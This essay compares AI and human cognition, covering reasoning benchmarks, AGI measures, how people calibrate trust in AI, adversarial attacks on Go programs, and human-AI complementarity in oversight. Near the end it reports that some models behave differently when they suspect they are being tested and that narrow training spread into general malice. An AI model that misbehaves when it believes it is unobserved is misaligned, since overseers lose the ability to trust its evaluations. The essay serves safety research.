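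Deciding what counts as an irrelevant obstacle can be hard. Suppose abc changes to abd, and a model has to change pqrs in the same way. GPT models did well on puzzles of this kind, but Martha Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did much worse when the puzzle gave the alphabet in a different order, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to draw analogies was not robust. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap between the models and people.

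A similar dispute concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what they think is inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. But Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the question stated what the changes implied, for example that a person can see into a transparent bag. The models had apparently failed to make these inferences about the world, rather than being unable to represent a belief.

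With enough help of this kind, a defender could excuse almost any failure. Whether the help is fair depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Explaining transparency to a model is reasonable if the test is of whether it can represent a false belief, but not if the model is going to predict what customers will notice in a shop window.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. A model that adds by combining positions on a helix can be competent at addition if the method works for new numbers. Memorising a table of sums doesn't count as competence, because the table is no help with a sum that isn't in it. One might object that human thinking must be the standard because it is the only certain example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human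 abilities, but want them to revise their list of abilities as they learn how models work.

### Towers and river crossings

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether the fault lies with the machine or the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves M is therefore

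M(N) = 2 · M(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy eventually fell to zero as the number of discs grew. They also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard, and giving them the procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were limited in their ability to carry out logical steps.

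*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the models had to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi. In a preliminary test, several leading models were highly accurate when asked instead to write a program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. The comment also argues that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, because each move follows from a simple rule.

Another puzzle involved taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who could be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions had no solution, so failing to solve them was no mistake. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed on smaller versions. They also reported that giving models the procedure didn't help with a less familiar puzzle that took fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi.

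*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated two of the experiments with changes. When given only river crossings that had a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models could give their moves in stages, which made the length of the answer less of an obstacle, but they still began to fail at around eight discs. The river-crossing failures therefore came largely from a faulty test, while the Tower of Hanoi failures reflected a real weakness in these models.

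The models still have that weakness even though they can write the program. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they had probably seen many solutions to it. A model that writes the program can state the procedure, but listing the moves tests whether it can follow the procedure for a long time without a mistake. A patient person could make 255 moves with pen and paper, but would probably lose track doing it in their head. Many systems can now run their own programs, and for them, failing to list the moves is weak evidence of which puzzles they can solve.

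### Measures of general intelligence

Researchers who want to measure general intelligence have to decide how closely to base their tests on human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its test closely on them. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it tests, each worth 10% of the score, come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores correlate in people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

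This approach reveals gaps that a single average over many exams would hide. But abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, so a few questions may be enough to test an ability in a person but not in a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also bases its list on research into human cognition, but predicts that AI systems will have cognitive processes that people lack. A list of human abilities would not cover these. Mitchell also told Riley that individual people aren't all that general, and that she thinks their generality comes more from living among others.

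Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. The paper instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By this standard, 924 hours of practice at *Frostbite* would count heavily against DQN even if it had matched the professional's score. To make the comparison fair, ARC puzzles rely only on basic ideas about objects, small numbers and geometry, which some psychologists think are innate in people. The puzzles therefore assume some human starting knowledge but don't require a system to reason as humans do. High scores still need interpreting, since o3's 87.5% required computing that cost an estimated $5,000 per puzzle.

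Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the least. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it for an agent π as

Υ(π) = the sum, over every computable environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.2 in the other scores about 0.119. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the harder one scores only about 0.094.

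This measure could in principle apply to a person, an octopus or a machine, but nobody can calculate it, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure for finding the shortest program. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which agent ranks higher. And because simple environments count most, an agent could score highly without being good at anything people need. Tests based on human abilities at least cover tasks that matter to us, but CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on an article in *Science* that urges researchers to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person.

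### Comparing people and models across 258 experiments

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, from 100 papers, into a common format and gave them to 50 models. They measured how closely the models resembled people, not how able the models were. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Resemblance is relevant to Mancoridis and colleagues' condition because a test designed for people is safer to use on a machine that responds as people do.

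For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the square of the correlation between the models' average answers and people's. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. The best models scored 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. When they compared one half of the human participants with the other and corrected for the smaller groups, the scores were between 0.92 and 0.95. Larger models were more like people, but this likeness grew much more slowly than scores in mathematics, science and programming.

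Wu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. They repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants to see whether the original data were unreliable. The new answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably the fairer comparison, because it allows for differences between groups of participants, and it makes the gap look smaller. Gemini also recognised which paper some of the experiments came from, but this wasn't associated with a closer match to people.

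Models might also differ from people by reasoning better. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini resembled people more in the experiments where it did better relative to them. But this is a small sample, and the researchers had looked for tasks on which people do nearly as well as possible. On other tasks, such as the stew problems, a model can become less human-like as it improves.

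Gemini was least like people on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. This fits the idea that people learn about objects partly by handling them, although the model may have had trouble following the scenes. Results also varied greatly within each topic, even among experiments from a single paper, so a model that judges blame as people do in one experiment may not do so in the next.

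## Does trust require thinking alike?

Most people who rely on an AI system guess what it can do from a few of its answers, without testing it as a psychologist would. They judge a new colleague the same way, assuming that someone who can solve a differential equation can also add. With a colleague the guess is usually safe, because people mostly find the same things hard and learn the easy ones first.

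### From one answer to the next

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) explain the reasoning behind such guesses. Suppose able people solve an easy problem 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while weak people solve them 70% and 10% of the time. Seeing someone solve the hard problem multiplies the odds that they are able by 6, but seeing them solve the easy one multiplies those odds by only about 1.4. Seeing them fail the easy problem divides the odds by 6, while seeing them fail the hard one divides the odds by only 2.25. Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one therefore reveal the most about a person's ability.

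People expect machines to struggle with the problems humans find hard, even when the machines don't. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and was no more likely to fail on the problems people found hard. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as they did for a person.

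In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy type and 23% of the hard type, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard type. But when the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that making a machine seem human can make people worse at using it.

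The same habit can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. After seeing mistakes like the second, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. However, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) suggests that errors unlike a person's may change what people believe about a tool without changing what they will pay to use it.

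Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses on a larger scale. People estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, and could then revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did, and collected 18,972 examples. They used these to train a small network to predict people's revisions.

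They then compared the predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the probability of success that people expect, each answer scores

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where α sets how much wrong answers matter. When α was 1, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best. When α was 99, which suits someone who uses a model only if they are at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last. Its many right answers had led people to expect success where it failed. The gap was small, though (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, where 1 is perfect), and anyone with that much at stake would presumably look at more than one answer.

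Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, will make no mistakes.

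People's confidence in an AI also carries over between unrelated tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who were 10 points more confident in an AI at the end of one task were 3 to 4 points more confident at the start of the next, unrelated task. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

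### Mistakes on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, they found that the models failed more often on questions people consider hard. But they found almost no level of difficulty low enough for a user to stop worrying about errors. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get 3913 plus 92 wrong.

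The mistakes had also become harder to notice. Early models often produced something that was plainly not an answer, whereas later ones gave plausible wrong answers. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to judge the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They reliably judged only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters.

None of these models reasoned at length before answering, and results in school mathematics have since changed. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 93.2% when it could reason first, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 99.4%. With reasoning, the strongest models made fewer errors than the examinees at every level of difficulty. But one version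 of Alibaba's Qwen3 failed 11 of the 204 easier problems after reasoning, although it had solved the same 11 without it.

Park and colleagues point out that two models with the same score can fail on opposite kinds of problem. They find the share of hard problems on which a model errs more often than the examinees, and measure how many percentage points reasoning takes off that share. They then subtract the same figure for easy problems. If reasoning cuts the share from 90% to 30% on hard problems and from 80% to 40% on easy ones, the result is +20. Two versions of Claude Sonnet with similar accuracy scored −4.0 and +24.3. This measure shows where reasoning helped, which is not quite the same as where the remaining mistakes are.

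A user can't judge how likely a model is to be wrong by how long it thinks. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that capable models write more about problems that people find hard, even when those problems no longer lead to more errors.

Outside mathematics, models still fail at some simple questions. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, several leading models recommended walking because it was so close, although the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions like this, in which numbers prompt a calculation and distract from something that makes the plan impossible. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept the questions that a model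 had got wrong. Models could often state the missing fact when asked about it without the distracting task, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway in 44% of cases. The failure is therefore closer to a lapse than to ignorance, but the user still gets bad advice.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

Go offers a clear example of a weakness that no one would expect from a person of similar strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that a competent amateur would deal with.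 Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More calculation reduced the problem, but the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against this weakness. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the trick to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent, but after further training, that opponent won 92% of the time with a slight variation of the trick. For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. A new opponent, which needed less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, still beat it in 81% of games at one superhuman setting. For the third,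 they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which was vulnerable to the same kind of trick.

People regard the variations as minor, and a player who understands the trick can easily teach a novice to defend against it. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea that connects them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

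The weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner, because ordinary opponents don't play this way. It matters a great deal when someone can gain by finding it, as a thief could with a program that approves payments.

### The case for different mistakes

A machine's unfamiliar mistakes are hard to predict, but people and machines that fail on different questions can correct each other. A machine that thought exactly like its user would overlook whatever the user overlooked.

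In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy could be gained by combining human and AI judgments. They collected 3,957 questions like those that people overseeing AI have to answer, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. The plurality vote of three people answering without help was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right 78.0% of the time (65.3 + 12.7).

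If their errors had been unrelated, people and Sonnet would both have been wrong on about 13% of the questions (0.375 × 0.347), and the ceiling would have been 87%, but both were wrong on 22%. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person therefore gives a more useful second opinion on a model's answer than another model does, at least for this pair of models. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks that both people and models often get wrong, so a second opinion will often help less on other tasks.

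Nobody knows in advance whether to believe the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between their answers, such as comparing how confident each was. Confidence is a weak guide, because wrong answers can be given about as confidently as right ones. Across 260 combinations of task, model and method, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than always relying on whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

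Showing people the model's work didn't solve the problem either. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers with reasons for each, and in another the model divided the question into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% and 64.5%). But on questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% or 22%. The help made their mistakes more like the model's, which removed much of the benefit of asking people. The researchers suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice, or showing evidence without the model's verdict.

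Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, argue that the whole field should aim to complement people. "Humans are not in short supply", they write, so there is little point in copying them, and a machine that made up for our weaknesses would be more useful. They also object to copying on moral grounds. A machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so building one out of curiosity would be wrong, and building one to do unpleasant work would be making a slave.

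The practical argument is stronger than the moral one, because a machine quite unlike us might also be able to suffer, and we would find it harder to notice. But Dietrich and colleagues still want the machine to understand human strengths and weaknesses, know when it can't solve a problem alone, ask the right person for help and be motivated to work in a team. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that these abilities matter because different mistakes are useful only if someone can tell when a mistake is likely. Many models can't yet do this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models of the time were overconfident about which tasks they could complete, and remained so as they worked through them.

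### Likeness, track record and checking

People might trust a machine because it seems to think as they do, because it has done well so far, or because someone checks its work.

Trust based on likeness to people is tempting because it needs very little evidence. One good answer is enough if you can fill in the rest from what you know about people. But a machine can match or exceed people on most of a task and still fail in different places than they would, as the Go programs and the car wash example show. Even real likeness has a drawback, because it makes mistakes harder to catch, though easier to foresee.

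A good track record can justify trust in a machine regardless of how it works. People trust pocket calculators without knowing whether they contain a multiplication table. But a record supports trust only in similar tasks, and only while the system stays the same and nobody is looking for its weak points. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record until someone found and exploited its weak points. Language models also change every few months, and users keep giving them new kinds of work.

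Researchers can use a model's record to predict how it will do on new tasks by looking at what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates how much each question demands of several broad abilities and uses a model's past results to predict its success. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, both from tests that were new to the method, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 83% of the time. The figure was 71% for OpenAI's o1. A method that relied on a network's representations of the questions scored about 40% for both models, which is worse than guessing. Careful records can therefore replace some of the intuition that misleads people, though the predictions are far from perfect.

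Checking a machine's answers requires the least of the machine. A computer can verify a formal proof whoever wrote it, and a programmer can run a program on test cases. This works whenever checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with an anagram.

Many important answers can't be checked in this way. A doctor who follows a machine's advice sees what happened to the patient but not what another treatment would have done. A forecast about the climate in 2080 may be settled too late to help. A non-specialist may need to learn a lot of chemistry before judging an answer about it. People disagree about what counts as a fair prison sentence. An agent with access to a company's computers may do something irreversible before anyone looks. In such cases people have to rely on the machine's record on tasks that somebody could check, and on some reason to think that it treats the new case the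 same way. Likeness to humans could provide that reason, but only if the machine generalises as people do and doesn't just talk like them.

### How taught values carry over

The problem is most serious with values, because developers can't give a model an example of every situation in which it should behave well. A child who learns not to read her sister's diary will usually understand that she shouldn't read her brother's letters either. A network could instead learn a rule about diaries, sisters or being caught, since all three fit the example. Users may not notice the danger because, according to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people who have to predict an AI's choices project their own onto it.

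Some taught behaviour spreads in ways that make sense for a person, as when models trained to write insecure code became malicious in general. Anthropic has found that good behaviour can spread too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes training older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, a quite different task from giving advice. Training on stories in which AIs behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

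However, Lindsey later wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the successes in the earlier experiments were not typical, or that developers can't yet reliably reproduce them. It is consistent with those experiments, which had already found that some lessons don't generalize broadly.

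A student who practises only on past papers may do well in the exam and badly afterwards, so narrow learning isn't necessarily a sign of an alien mind. To show that values carry over differently because the machine thinks differently, researchers would have to compare it with people who had received similar lessons. The Go programs come closer to such a comparison, since a novice can learn from an explanation what the programs failed to learn from many examples. Developers can give language models explanations, which they can't do with KataGo, and *Teaching Claude Why* provides some evidence that explanations help.

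A model's values are also harder to check than its answers. Developers can observe how a model behaves in a test, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. If a model behaves well partly because it thinks it is being tested, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave when it thinks it isn't.
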